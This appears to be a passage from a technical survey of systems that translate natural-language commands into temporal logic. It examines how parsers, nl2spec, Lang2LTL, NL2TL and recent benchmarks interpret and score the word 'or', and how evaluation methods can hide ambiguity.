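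The user study doesn't show how SLURP handled "or" in practice. Fourteen people directed a simulated robot through a building with bombs and hostages. Lignos and colleagues analysed 559 commands, after leaving out typing errors, jokes and orders that the robot couldn't carry out, and report that the system understood 526, or 94.1%. But they labelled the commands automatically from the system's own responses, so a command that SLURP turned into the wrong formula without reporting a problem would have counted as understood. The task also gave people little reason to offer the robot a choice, since it had to search every room and defuse every bomb. The known failures were more basic, such as the tagger labelling "Rescue" in "Rescue the hostages" as a noun, and were due in large part to training on newswire, which contains few commands.

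### Keeping up to forty parses

A parser that can rank several analyses of a sentence has information about its ambiguity, and throws that information away if it returns only the best one. Fushimi and colleagues keep it. Their method has three steps:

1. A CCG parser called depccg returns up to 40 parse trees for the sentence, each with a score.
2. A program called ccg2lambda combines the lexical entries in the order that each tree dictates.
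3. The method converts the results into STL, discards any that don't form a complete formula, and rewrites the rest in a standard form. Trees that lead to the same formula become one candidate, whose score is the sum of theirs. Dividing by the total makes the scores add up to 1.

The third step matters because different trees often have the same meaning. For instance, "reach B or C within 10 seconds" ends up as a single candidate. But the method merges formulas using rewriting rules rather than a full equivalence test, so it can only detect equivalences that somebody anticipated. A short list of rules could easily miss that G(r → F b) ∨ G(r → F d) and G(r → F(b ∨ d)) are equivalent in LTL.

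Fushimi and colleagues wrote 12 test sentences and worked out the readings of each by hand, finding one reading for seven sentences and several for the other five. The method produced the expected number of candidates for all 12 and recovered every reading. For comparison, the researchers gave the five ambiguous sentences to ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 Thinking), each in a fresh session, with a prompt that specified the propositions and the permitted operators.

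| Ambiguous sentence | Scores of the candidates | Readings ChatGPT found |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A | 0.677, 0.323 | 2 of 2 |
| Reach B within 10 seconds or reach C within 15 seconds while avoiding A | 0.863, 0.137 | 2 of 2 |
| Reach B within 10 seconds and then reach C within 15 seconds while avoiding A | 0.990, 0.010 | 0 of 2 |
| The same, with "and then reach D within 5 seconds" before "while" | 0.934, 0.060, 0.006 | 3 of 3 |
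| The same, with "or reach D within 5 seconds" before "while" | 0.500, 0.479, 0.015, 0.005, 0.0001 | 4 of 5 |

The last two sentences each have four phrases joined by three connectives, and four phrases can be bracketed in five ways. When two of the connectives are "and then", some bracketings describe the same sequence, which leaves only three distinct readings. Replacing one "and then" with "or" makes all five different. Five phrases have 14 bracketings and six have 42, so a six-phrase sentence can have more bracketings than the method keeps trees, and some readings could be dropped before anyone sees them.

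The scores should be trusted less than the list of candidates. For "reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the top candidate makes the robot avoid A only on the way to C. This wider formula scores about twice as high as the reading in which avoidance covers both places. The widest candidate scores highest for each of the first four sentences in the table, because the parser favours attaching "while avoiding A" to the nearest phrase. A system that simply executed the top candidate would therefore tend to pick the most permissive safety condition. For "reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the clues that Yang and colleagues collected favour the stricter reading.

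Small changes in wording also shift the scores. Giving B and C their own time limits raises the low-attachment reading's score from 0.677 to 0.863, although it's hard to see why the limits would make a speaker more likely to mean it. Fushimi and colleagues say that the scores reflect the parser's preferences, and they didn't compare them with human judgments.

The last sentence in the table shows how a cut-off could go wrong. In the two readings at the bottom, which together score less than 0.006, reaching D is an alternative to the whole sequence of B and then C. This is roughly what someone means by "do these two things, or else just do that one", which is an ordinary instruction. If the system dropped candidates below 1% to keep the user's list short, it would lose both readings, along with the reading of the fourth sentence in which the robot avoids A throughout.

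ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, of which 11 matched a reading on the researchers' list. Its mistakes had little to do with "or". It found every reading of the two sentences that combine only "or" and "while", and its main problem was timing. For the sentence about B and then C, one of its formulas was

F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15](C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A)),

in which the robot has to start avoiding A when it arrives at C, rather than when it sets out from B. For the last sentence it wrote a formula that keeps the robot out of A for 15 seconds when the whole task may take 25. Fushimi and colleagues caution that the result depends on the prompt, and with five sentences and one prompt it says little about language models in general. The parser has a sturdier advantage, which is that each of its candidates corresponds to a particular way of bracketing the sentence, so a user could learn *why* there are two formulas.

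The parser's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The same people wrote the lexicon, the sentences and the list of correct readings, and they describe the test as a set of case studies rather than a benchmark. No sentence has "or" under "always" or inside a prohibition, and none contains "unless". The lexicon and the list of correct readings have only inclusive disjunctions, so if ChatGPT had offered "reach B or reach C, but not both", it would have been marked wrong for adding a reading that the structure of the sentence doesn't support.

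The method also depends on explicit time limits. Fushimi and colleagues leave sentences without them to future work, so the method does not yet have a principled way to translate "go to the bookshelf or the desk".

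## How nl2spec and Lang2LTL translate "or"

A language model can translate "go to the bookshelf or the desk" without a grammar, a lexicon or a time limit. Since nobody writes an entry for "or", its meaning comes from what the model learned in training and from the examples in its prompt. nl2spec (2023) puts two worked translations into a prompt for a general-purpose model and lets a person correct the result. Lang2LTL (also 2023) trains a small model on tens of thousands of commands paired with formulas. Much stronger models have appeared since, so both systems' scores are out of date, but a stronger model trained on the same pairs would learn the same meaning of "or".

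### The nl2spec prompt

nl2spec's basic prompt begins with the meanings of the operators and a request to explain the translation step by step. The operators it permits do not include W or ⊕. Two worked examples follow:

- "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" becomes G(a → (c U b)).
- "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" becomes G(r → F g).

Neither sentence contains "or", so the model has to rely on its earlier training to translate the word. The prompt does settle a related question by translating "until" as U rather than as the weak until.

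Each example also includes a dictionary that pairs phrases with subformulas, such as "c is true until b" with c U b. Cosler and colleagues call these pairs sub-translations. For a new sentence, the model writes an explanation, a dictionary and a formula in the same format. The user can edit, delete or add pairs. nl2spec then puts the revised pairs into the prompt as given translations and queries the model again, repeating this process until the user approves the formula.

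The pairs let a user check a formula piece by piece, but they don't always show how the pieces combine. In one demonstration, a sentence forbids two grants from holding at the same time "until it is allowed", and nl2spec returns

G(¬(g₀ ∧ g₁) U a).

nl2spec also displays the pair for "do not hold at the same time", which is ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁). That pair is correct, but the whole formula is equivalent to G(¬(g₀ ∧ g₁) ∨ a) ∧ GF a, so it also requires permission to arrive infinitely often. Replacing U with W would remove this requirement and leave only G(¬(g₀ ∧ g₁) ∨ a). Cosler and colleagues describe the translation as correct, and it may be what a hardware designer wants. But a user who checked only the pair about the grants would not notice the extra requirement.

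### Why agreement between runs can hide an ambiguity

nl2spec can send the same prompt to the model several times and treat the answers as votes. A sub-translation's confidence score depends on how many runs produced it. The tool selects the one with the most votes and offers the others in a drop-down menu, so a user learns of a second reading if at least one run happens to produce it.

A sentence can have more than one reading even if all the runs agree, because the votes come from one model with one prompt and share the same bias. Most participants in the guessing game with the bouquet and the balloons were each just as consistent, so asking one of them three times would have revealed very little about the others.

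The settings can make this worse. Cosler and colleagues used three runs and a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how much a model's output varies. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each possible next symbol to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the choice between two readings depends on a single symbol, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2 the power is 5, so the probability of the more likely reading becomes

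0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.884.

All three runs then choose the more likely reading with probability 0.884³, or about 69%. If the original probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, all three would choose it over 99% of the time. The user would almost always see full agreement, even though the model assigned the other reading a probability of 0.2.

Runs can also disagree when the instruction is unambiguous. If one run returns (a U b) ∨ G a and another returns the equivalent a U (b ∨ G a), they split the vote unless the tool checks for equivalence. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), from the same group, returned to the problem of ambiguity in a later tool for hardware specifications, and name multiple plausible translations as one of two main challenges.

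### The test with 36 sentences

To test nl2spec, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for specifications they expected to be hard for a neural translator. The experts wrote 36, each a single sentence with at most five atomic propositions, and gave the formula they intended for each. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the expert's intended meaning, so another reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence counted as an error.

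| Model | First attempt | Four test sentences added to the prompt | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 16 (44.4%) | 21 (58.3%) | 31 (86.1%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 12 (33.3%) | 17 (47.2%) | 21 (58.3%) |
| Bloom | 5 (13.8%) | not reported | not reported |

The GPT-3.5-turbo figures come from the conference version, Cosler (2023). Two earlier systems did far worse, with one and two correct translations.

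Adding four test sentences to the prompt helped less than the table suggests, because those sentences stayed in the test and Codex had previously failed on three of them. The researchers did the editing behind the 86.1% themselves, and they knew which formula each expert wanted. They repaired 15 of Codex's 20 failures in at most three rounds, with an average of 1.86. This shows that a person can steer nl2spec to a known formula, but not that a user would notice a wrong one, which is the harder part when the formula looks plausible.

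Cosler and colleagues found that at least 9 of the 36 sentences were ambiguous. They distinguish ambiguity about operator precedence from ambiguity about what a phrase means, and their example of each involves a disjunction.

### "Until … or always"

For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert wrote (a U b) ∨ G a and nl2spec returned a U (b ∨ G a). Adding brackets to the sub-translation of "a holds until b holds" produced the expert's version. Both formulas are equivalent to a W b, so the correction changed the brackets but not the meaning. If the researchers counted the first answer as wrong, nl2spec's first-attempt score with Codex should be 17 of 36 instead of 16.

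Brackets do matter in a longer sentence from the same test. It starts with "If b holds then, in the next step" and goes on to require that "c holds until a holds or always c holds". The expert's formula is

b → X((c U a) ∨ G c).

The words "or always c holds" could also apply to everything before them, which gives (b → X(c U a)) ∨ G c. On the trace {b} {c} {c} …, where *c* holds at every step after the first, the expert's formula is true, but this one is false because *a* never holds and *c* doesn't hold at the first step. Moving G c outside X requires *c* to hold one step earlier, so an otherwise harmless ambiguity changes the meaning of the formula.

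### "In the next two steps"

"Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" contains no "or", but the expert translated it with one, as G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires *b* at the same step as *a* or at the next. nl2spec returned G(a → XX b), which requires *b* exactly two steps later. The sentence has at least two other readings, in which *b* holds at one of the following two steps or at both. The table shows what each reading requires when *a* holds at the first step.

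| Trace | b ∨ X b (expert) | XX b (nl2spec) | X b ∨ XX b | X b ∧ XX b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} ∅ ∅ | true | false | false | false |
| {a} {b} ∅ | true | false | true | false |
| {a} ∅ {b} | false | true | true | false |
| {a} {b} {b} | true | true | true | true |

The expert's formula is arguably the least obvious of the four, since it counts the current step as one of the "next two". Neither it nor nl2spec's formula implies the other. A cautious translator can safely default to X b ∧ XX b, which implies the other three. The instruction about reaching B and then C or D had no such default.

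The researchers fixed the translation by replacing the sub-translation with b ∨ X b. A user can make this fix only if they notice the problem and can write the disjunction in LTL, and a user who can do both may not need much help with the phrase.

### "One of the following"

The sentence "One of the following aps will hold at all instances: a,b,c" has the reference formula G(a ∨ b ∨ c), where "aps" is short for atomic propositions. At each step at least one of the three must hold, and it may be a different one each time. There are at least two rival readings:

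- **The same one throughout:** G a ∨ G b ∨ G c
- **Exactly one at each step:** G((a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ c) ∧ ¬(b ∧ c))

| Trace | Reference formula | The same one throughout | Exactly one at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} {b} {c} | true | false | true |
| {a, b} {a} | true | true | false |
| {a} {a, b} {b} | true | false | false |

The reference formula reads "one of" inclusively and gives "always" wide scope. Each choice weakens the requirement, so the formula allows more than either alternative. That might suit someone writing about three backup power supplies. If *a*, *b* and *c* are three people, one of whom has to stay on duty for a whole shift, the intended meaning is more likely to be G a ∨ G b ∨ G c.

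Codex translated this sentence as the expert wanted, but the open model Bloom did not. When Cosler and colleagues gave Bloom the sub-translations from Codex, it also produced the reference formula. Bloom solved 4 of 11 such sentences this way, which the researchers take as evidence that better sub-translations lead to better formulas, even without a person involved. But one model's interpretation of "one of" can also carry over to another model without anyone considering the alternatives.

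### Answers in the later prompt and in the reference formulas

Cosler and colleagues later added four sentences to the prompt, including "a holds until b holds or always a holds". That sentence gives the model a worked example of "or", with separate dictionary entries for each half and for "or" itself.

In a second added sentence, *a* and *b* cannot hold at the same time, and "one of them holds in every time step". Its translation is G¬(a ∧ b) ∧ G(a ∨ b), which is equivalent to G(a ⊕ b). Because the first condition already rules out both holding, "one of them" can stay inclusive, as in the sentence about *a*, *b* and *c*. The accompanying explanation wrongly paraphrases the first condition as "neither a nor b" holding, which would be G(¬a ∧ ¬b) and would contradict the second condition.

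A third example is "a can only happen if b happend before", with the answer ¬a U b. This is the strong version of the prohibition, which fails if neither event ever occurs. The permitted operators did not include W, but the weak version can be written without it as (¬a U b) ∨ G¬a. A model that follows the example will leave out G¬a, the disjunct that allows for neither event occurring.

One of the five sentences that nl2spec never got right, "a releases b", also hides a disjunction. In the usual definition of the LTL operator "release", *b* has to hold up to and including the first step at which *a* holds, or for ever if *a* never does:

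(b U (a ∧ b)) ∨ G b.

The reference formula, as printed, is (b U (b ∧ ¬a)) ∨ G b. It accepts the trace {b} ∅, in which *b* stops holding although *a* has not occurred. The negation looks like a mistake, and a model that used the standard definition would have been marked wrong.

### The three modules of Lang2LTL

Lang2LTL divides the work into three steps. For a command to go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank, they are:

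1. **Recognition.** GPT-4, prompted with examples, picks out the phrases that refer to places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. **Grounding.** A language model turns each phrase, and the stored description of each landmark, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system matches each phrase to the landmark with the most similar embedding, in this case a Walmart and a Chase bank.
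3. **Lifted translation.** The system replaces the places with letters, which gives "Go to A, but only after visiting B". A fine-tuned model called T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, translates this into F A ∧ (¬A U B), and the system puts the landmarks back.

The recognition step does not interpret the structure of the sentence. In one of the prompt's examples, a robot has to move "through yellow region or small red room and then to large green room". The correct answer lists only the three places, so the lifted translation step determines whether the robot must go to the green room after either of the other two or only after the red room.

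During grounding, Lang2LTL can make a choice that the user never mentioned. If a map contains two Starbucks with the same description, it picks one at random. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that the robot should ask the user. "Go to Starbucks" could also mean F s₁ ∨ F s₂, which would let the planner choose the nearer Starbucks.

Recognition and grounding were each about 98% accurate, while the full system translated 81.83% of commands correctly in 21 cities, so most of the errors probably came from lifted translation. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) objects that most datasets test lifted translation but not grounding, but lifted translation is the step that determines what "or" means.

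Liu and colleagues found that type-constrained decoding improved this step. As T5 writes a formula, the system blocks any symbol that would break the grammar of LTL. This prevents malformed formulas but not wrong connectives. In Lang2LTL's bracketless notation, ∨ F b F d and ∧ F b F d differ by one symbol, and both are well formed.

### Where "or" occurs in the training data

Liu and colleagues started with 1,156 English commands and 15 formula templates from a catalogue of robot missions. Varying the number of places from one to five gave 47 lifted formulas. Swapping the letters that stand for places expanded the dataset to 2,125 formulas with 49,655 English commands.

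None of the 15 templates expresses a choice between goals. The template for visiting several places is F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, and no template has the same form with ∨ instead of ∧. The published examples show that the word "or" and the symbol ∨ both occur in the data for other reasons.

| Wording | Template | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| "make sure to never reach either Citibank, or Seybolt Park" | Global avoidance | G¬a ∧ G¬b |
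| visit a place "two or more than two times" | Lower restricted avoidance | F(a ∧ (a U (¬a ∧ (¬a U F a)))) |
| stay at one place "unless you see Beaches Museum" | Wait | a W b |
| visit a place "exactly twice" | Exact restricted avoidance | a formula with four ∨ signs |

In the prohibition, "or" corresponds to ∧, which is its usual meaning in English prohibitions. In "two or more", it is part of a number. The formula for "exactly twice" contains ∨, but the sentence has no "or". A model would not learn from these pairs that "go to A or B" means F A ∨ F B. It would see many ways of expressing F A ∧ F B, which is probably the nearest match to that instruction.

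The models also generalised poorly to types of formula missing from their training data. When Liu and colleagues removed whole types from the training set and tested on them, only GPT-3 and GPT-4, working from prompts, achieved meaningful accuracy. Even they succeeded mainly on formulas that were short or shared parts with the types they had seen. A choice between goals was a missing type of this kind.

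A robot that gets a "Wait" order on its way to the supermarket immediately violates *a* W *b*, unless *b* already holds. The template table uses W and states that *b* may never hold, but the examples in the GPT-4 prompt translate "wait at b till you see h" as *b* U *h*. Under that translation, a robot that keeps waiting at *b* fails if *h* never appears.

### "Alternatively" worked and "either … or" failed

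Before the robot demonstration, Liu and colleagues trained T5 further on 120,000 pairs that did include choices. They made each pair by joining two commands from the existing data with a conjunction or a disjunction. If the commands have the formulas φ and ψ, the new formula is φ ∧ ψ or φ ∨ ψ.

This makes "or" inclusive and puts ∨ outside both commands. For "go to the bookshelf or the desk", the result is F b ∨ F d, which is equivalent to F(b ∨ d). But joining two commands doesn't produce G(b ∨ d), where a single "always" applies to the whole choice. Nor does it directly produce F((b ∨ d) ∧ F c), the reading of "Go to the bookshelf or the desk, then the couch" that requires the couch in either case. An equivalent formula can only come from joining two commands that each mention the couch. A sentence that mentions the couch once looks more like a single visit joined to a sequence, F b ∨ F(d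 ∧ F c), so the training favours that formula.

The two lists of robot commands contain 58 altogether, and Lang2LTL translated 52 correctly. Four offer a choice between goals:

| Command | Lang2LTL | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to bookshelf, alternatively go to metal desk" | success | misunderstood |
| "Go to counter, alternatively go to metal desk" | success | misunderstood |
| "Go to elevator, alternatively go to staircase" | success | misunderstood |
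| "either go to bookshelf then desk A, or go to couch" | wrong formula | misunderstood |

The natural formula for the command that failed is F(b ∧ F d) ∨ F c. It joins two formulas that the templates cover, so composition could have produced it. The wording is therefore a likely cause of the failure. The three successful commands all use "alternatively", and the conjunctions in the lists mostly use "in addition". Liu and colleagues say that the model seems to overfit some of its training sentences, and that it failed on some patterns missing from the composed data. The model may have learned "alternatively" as a signal for ∨ without learning much about "either … or", which ordinary users are more likely to say.

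The three successes don't show which meaning of "or" the users had in mind. A planner that stops as soon as F b ∨ F d is true will normally visit only one place. Its trace then also satisfies F b ⊕ F d, so someone who reads "or" as exclusive would accept it too. The two readings give different results only when something else takes the robot to the other place, such as a later errand or a route that passes it.

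### A random pick for "either … or"

Liu and colleagues used Code-as-Policies for comparison, a system in which a language model writes Python code for the robot instead of a formula. They wrote its prompt, which includes sample programs. The one for "either go to steel gate or doorway" puts the two places in a list, picks one at random and drives the robot there.

This translation treats "or" as permission for the robot to choose, and the choice is made before the robot moves. The program names one destination, which suggests an exclusive reading, but the robot can still pass the other place on the way.

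An early random choice also throws away useful information. With F g ∨ F d, where *g* is the gate and *d* is the doorway, a planner can go to the nearer place or avoid one that it can't reach. If the gate is locked, a program that chooses at random first fails half the time, even though it could have gone to the doorway. If the user adds "never go to the doorway", the planner always goes to the gate, but the random program still picks the doorway in half of its runs.

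The "misunderstood" labels in the table are puzzling, because any run that reaches the bookshelf or the desk satisfies F b ∨ F d, including one that visits both. Either the generated code took the robot to neither place, or the researchers judged the code by a stricter standard than the formula they accepted from Lang2LTL. If they labeled code "misunderstood" because it visited both places, they were reading "alternatively" as exclusive.

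### NL2TL starts from the formula

*NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) included choices in its data from the start, whereas Lang2LTL had to add them afterwards. *NL2TL* did this by creating the formulas before the sentences. A program builds random STL formulas, joining their parts with ∧, ∨, →, ↔ or U. GPT-3 then describes each formula in English, and human annotators correct the description until it matches. In a second version of the process, GPT-3 first translates each formula into English and back, which filters out formulas too strange to describe.

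About 150 hours of work produced 15,108 new pairs, or roughly 36 seconds per pair. Chen and colleagues added about 13,000 pairs from earlier datasets on navigation and circuits. Some of the earlier sentences contain ordinary choices, such as "go thru the yellow or red box to get to the green box". Its formula, F((red ∨ yellow) ∧ F green), gives both alternatives the same final destination. Lang2LTL's composed pairs lack this structure.

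Writing the formula first removes the ambiguity of "or" from the training data, although the word remains ambiguous in ordinary use. An "or" in a new sentence usually comes from a ∨ in the formula. The list of connectives has no ⊕, so an exclusive choice could appear only in a roundabout form such as ¬(a ↔ b). A model trained on these pairs learns to translate "or" as inclusive because the pairs contain almost no other reading. The larger version of T5 reproduced 97.52% of the formulas in a test on held-out pairs and 90.12% in a test on instructions from volunteers. These high scores show that the model has learned the inclusive convention, which users may not share.

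Some of the examples that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3 have a looser connection between sentence and formula. In one, *p* should hold until *q* happens, then *r*, "or else" *s*. Without its time bounds, the formula is

((p U q) → r) ∨ s.

A robot that does nothing satisfies this formula, because *p* U *q* is false, which makes the implication true. But someone who says "or else" normally means that *s* has to happen if the rest does not.

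Another example has the scope of "or" wrong. The sentence requires that at every moment from 489 to 663, either *p* leads to *q* or *s* happens. "At every moment" comes before "either", so the natural translation is

G[489,663]((p → q) ∨ s).

The formula in the prompt is G[489,663](p → q) ∨ s. The *s* lies outside the "always" and is checked only at time 0, before the interval begins. If *s* holds at time 0 and never again, *p* can occur at time 500 without *q* and the formula is still true. If *s* holds throughout the interval but not at time 0, the same event makes the formula false, although the English sentence is true. Chen and colleagues used this sentence and formula as a model answer when they asked GPT-3 to turn English into formulas for the rest of the dataset.

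## What accuracy tests reveal about "or", and what they hide

Chen and colleagues reported 97.52% accuracy for NL2TL, meaning that a model reproduced the dataset's formula for that share of test sentences. Most tests of translators likewise give each sentence one reference formula and count a model's formula as correct if it matches. Tests differ in what counts as a match, and this can decide whether the translation of a sentence with "or" passes.

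### Two ways to compare formulas

Exact match requires the same symbols in the same order. Logical equivalence accepts any formula that is true of the same traces. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, use equivalence and define the success rate over N sentences as

SR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(φ̂ᵢ ≡ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the reference formula for sentence *i*, φ̂ᵢ is the model's formula, and 1(…) is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if not. A software library called Spot does the checking.

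Suppose a test contains "Always stay at the bookshelf or the desk", and the annotator wrote G(b ∨ d).

| Model's answer | Exact match | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| G(b ∨ d) | correct | correct |
| G(d ∨ b) | wrong | correct |
| G b ∨ G d | wrong | wrong |
| G(b ⊕ d) | wrong | wrong |

Exact match rejects G(d ∨ b) because of the order of the letters. This can happen with NL2TL's data, where "the yellow or red box" became red ∨ yellow, so exact match would mark a model wrong for keeping the English word order.

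Checking for equivalence fixes that problem but still rejects G b ∨ G d, which is the right formula if the user wants the robot to pick one place and stay there. The checker treats *b* and *d* as independent, so it also rejects G(b ⊕ d), even if the robot can't be in two places at once and no possible run could distinguish it from the reference formula.

An annotator who preferred G b ∨ G d would have reversed the verdicts. If 100 sentences of this kind were all annotated with ∨ inside G, a model that always puts ∨ inside would score 100% and one that always puts it outside would score 0%, although both may be equally good at LTL. A model that asked the user which reading they meant would also score 0%.

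Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) used both standards in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*. For short sentences from academic datasets, they required identical strings, which they call "binary accuracy". For aerospace requirements, they had two experts judge whether the formulas were equivalent, which they call "exact match". Percentages with the same label may therefore measure different things.

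### Five recent evaluations

Ma and colleagues tested Req2LTL, in which a language model breaks a requirement into a tree of clauses and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tried to get good translations from small models that run locally. Their system adds similar solved examples to the prompt and blocks ungrammatical output. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model with rewards for formulas that pass automatic checks. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six off-the-shelf models two worked examples and graded 450 formulas by hand. Bayat and colleagues generated random formulas, used rules to convert them into English, and had three language models paraphrase the results. Of the five studies, theirs tested the newest models, including Claude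 Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

| Evaluation | Test set | Best automatic result | Results on "or" or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 112 aerospace requirements | 88.4% (Req2LTL with GPT-4o) | single examples |
| Andresel and colleagues | nl2spec's 36 sentences | 75.0% (Qwen2.5-14B), or 50.0% without overlapping examples | single examples |
| Quansah and Bonnah | a held-out tenth of 218,871 requirements | 27.8% (NeuroNL2LTL) | share of errors due to scope |
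| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences for 1,475 formulas | 69.0% (Claude Opus 4.7 with examples) | none |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements, five attempts each | 83% on a single attempt (GPT 5.2) | results for single requirements |

None of the five gives a separate score for sentences containing "or". The overall scores don't show how well a system handles "or", because it could get every "or" wrong and still do well on a test with few of them. The individual examples and error analyses are more informative.

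### Accepting more than one reading

Andresel and colleagues scored the 36 nl2spec sentences in two ways. For the strict score, only the reading the expert intended counted as correct, as in the original test. For the lenient score, plausible alternatives also counted, so it depends on someone's judgement of what is plausible.

They also noticed that 15 of their 137 stored examples had the same structure as 15 of the test sentences, so they ran the test with and without those examples.

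| Stored examples | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| With overlap | 27 (75.0%) | 28 (77.8%) |
| Without overlap | 18 (50.0%) | 23 (63.9%) |

Without the overlapping examples, five of the 18 "errors" were defensible readings. Adding those examples raised the strict score by nine sentences but the lenient score by only five, so on balance about four of the nine extra sentences came from matching the expert's preference rather than from producing more sensible formulas.

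One of the sentences shows how this works, and it hides a disjunction. For "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the reference formula is

G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c).

The reference formula requires *c* whenever at least one of *a* and *b* is missing, since ¬(a ∧ b) is equivalent to ¬a ∨ ¬b. Without the overlapping examples, LTLGuard produced G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which requires *c* only when both are missing. Many English speakers would probably interpret the instruction the same way. A trace on which *a* always holds and *b* and *c* never do satisfies LTLGuard's formula but violates the reference.

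When the stored examples included a near-copy of the sentence, LTLGuard produced the reference formula. Andresel and colleagues then changed the formula stored with that near-copy, and the output changed accordingly. A single example can determine how LTLGuard interprets a hidden "or". This is useful for a company that has its own conventions, but misleading in a test of whether the system understands the sentence.

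They also report a plain mistake with ∨. They gave the system three requirements that contradict each other: every request must be granted, requests are never granted, and some request will be made. With two wordings of the second requirement, one version of LTLGuard translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with ∨ instead of ∧. If *r* is a request and *g* a grant, the result is

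G(r → F g) ∨ G¬g ∨ F r.

Every trace satisfies this formula. If a request ever arrives, F r is true, and if none does, G(r → F g) is true because there is nothing to grant. A check for contradictions therefore does not flag it.

### Two aerospace requirements

Ma and colleagues illustrate GPT-4o's failures with two requirements. In the first, when a certain mode is valid, a spacecraft's output "will be set to" one of four navigation computations, joined by "or". Let *m* stand for the mode and o₁ to o₄ for the outputs.

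- **GPT-4o:** G(m → (o₁ ∨ o₂ ∨ o₃ ∨ o₄))
- **Reference:** G(m → (F o₁ ∨ F o₂ ∨ F o₃ ∨ F o₄))

GPT-4o handled the "or" correctly and lost the point for leaving out F ("eventually"). Ma and colleagues explain that the system may need time to determine the right computation, but the sentence being translated doesn't mention this fact about navigation systems. GPT-4o's formula is stricter than the reference formula, since an output that is already set also counts as eventually set. The reference formula even accepts {m} ∅ ∅ {o₁}, where the output arrives after the mode has ended.

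The second requirement combines "or" with "unless". While the system uses two navigation modules (*D*), the attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings (*A*), unless the system switches to a single module (*S*) or the GPS signal returns (*R*).

- **GPT-4o:** G((D ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬R) → A)
- **Reference:** G(D → (A U (S ∨ R)))

Ma and colleagues count the missing U as an error, but GPT-4o's formula seems the better translation. The ordinary until requires *S* or *R* to happen. If both modules work perfectly for the whole mission and GPS never returns, the system violates the reference formula even though it meets the requirement. GPT-4o's formula is equivalent to G(D → (A ∨ S ∨ R)), which applies the standing reading of "unless", G(a ∨ b), whenever *D* holds.

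Even so, GPT-4o's low score seems mostly fair. On its own, it translated 49 of the 112 requirements correctly (43.8%). It identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions but had trouble combining them, and Req2LTL's tree of clauses raised the score to 88.4%. When Ma and colleagues removed the tree, the score fell to 65.2%. They attribute all the remaining errors to ambiguity or missing context in the requirements.

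Req2LTL, though, by convention puts G in front of any requirement that has no explicit temporal marker. This suits a standing requirement, but not a one-time instruction such as "go to the bookshelf or the desk", which also has no marker. Even if the later steps produced F b ∨ F d, the result would be G(F b ∨ F d), which requires the robot to keep returning to the bookshelf or the desk for ever.

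### Scope errors

Quansah and Bonnah provide the closest thing to a measurement of scope. NeuroNL2LTL rejects formulas that no trace satisfies and formulas that every trace satisfies. The second check would catch the faulty disjunction from LTLGuard. But 71.6% of NeuroNL2LTL's wrong translations passed both checks, and the researchers examined 100 of those by hand:

- 41% had the wrong logical scope, such as (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r).
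- 28% confused until, weak until and release.
- 17% had a wrong, missing or invented proposition.
- 14% had other problems, mostly in connecting the sentence to its domain.

The paper gives two slightly different figures for how many formulas pass the checks, but on either figure, scope errors affect between a fifth and a quarter of all translations. It is not known how many of these errors involve "or". The checks don't catch a misread "or", because G(b ∨ d), G b ∨ G d, F b ∨ F d and F b ⊕ F d all pass.

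NeuroNL2LTL's design has the same ambiguity. The model first writes a restricted English, which a parser converts into LTL. Under the published rules, G φ becomes "always," followed by the English for φ, and φ ∨ ψ becomes the English for each part with "or" between them. Both G(b ∨ d) and (G b) ∨ d therefore become "always, b or d", so the English alone can't determine the formula. The software presumably adds brackets, since its repair step can insert missing ones and Quansah and Bonnah report that 15 million formulas were recovered after translation into the restricted English and back.

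To find out what makes a formula hard to translate, Bayat and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of success to several measures at once. The size of the formula's Büchi automaton had a coefficient of −0.815, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.815) ≈ 0.44 if the other measures stay the same. The number of symbols in the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark had a coefficient of −0.438, and the depth of nested temporal operators had one of −0.257. The length of the English sentence had little effect.

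The regression treats ∨ like any other symbol, so it can't show whether "or" is unusually hard, but it suggests that some readings are harder to produce than others. Not counting brackets, G b ∨ G d has five symbols and G(b ∨ d) has four, and the first also needs a larger automaton. The exclusive reading of "go to the bookshelf or the desk" is also more complex than the inclusive one, because the permitted operators don't include ⊕ and a model has to write something like ¬(F b ↔ F d). If the pattern holds for such short formulas, models will do worse when the user wants one fixed place or "not both", even if the sentence makes that clear.

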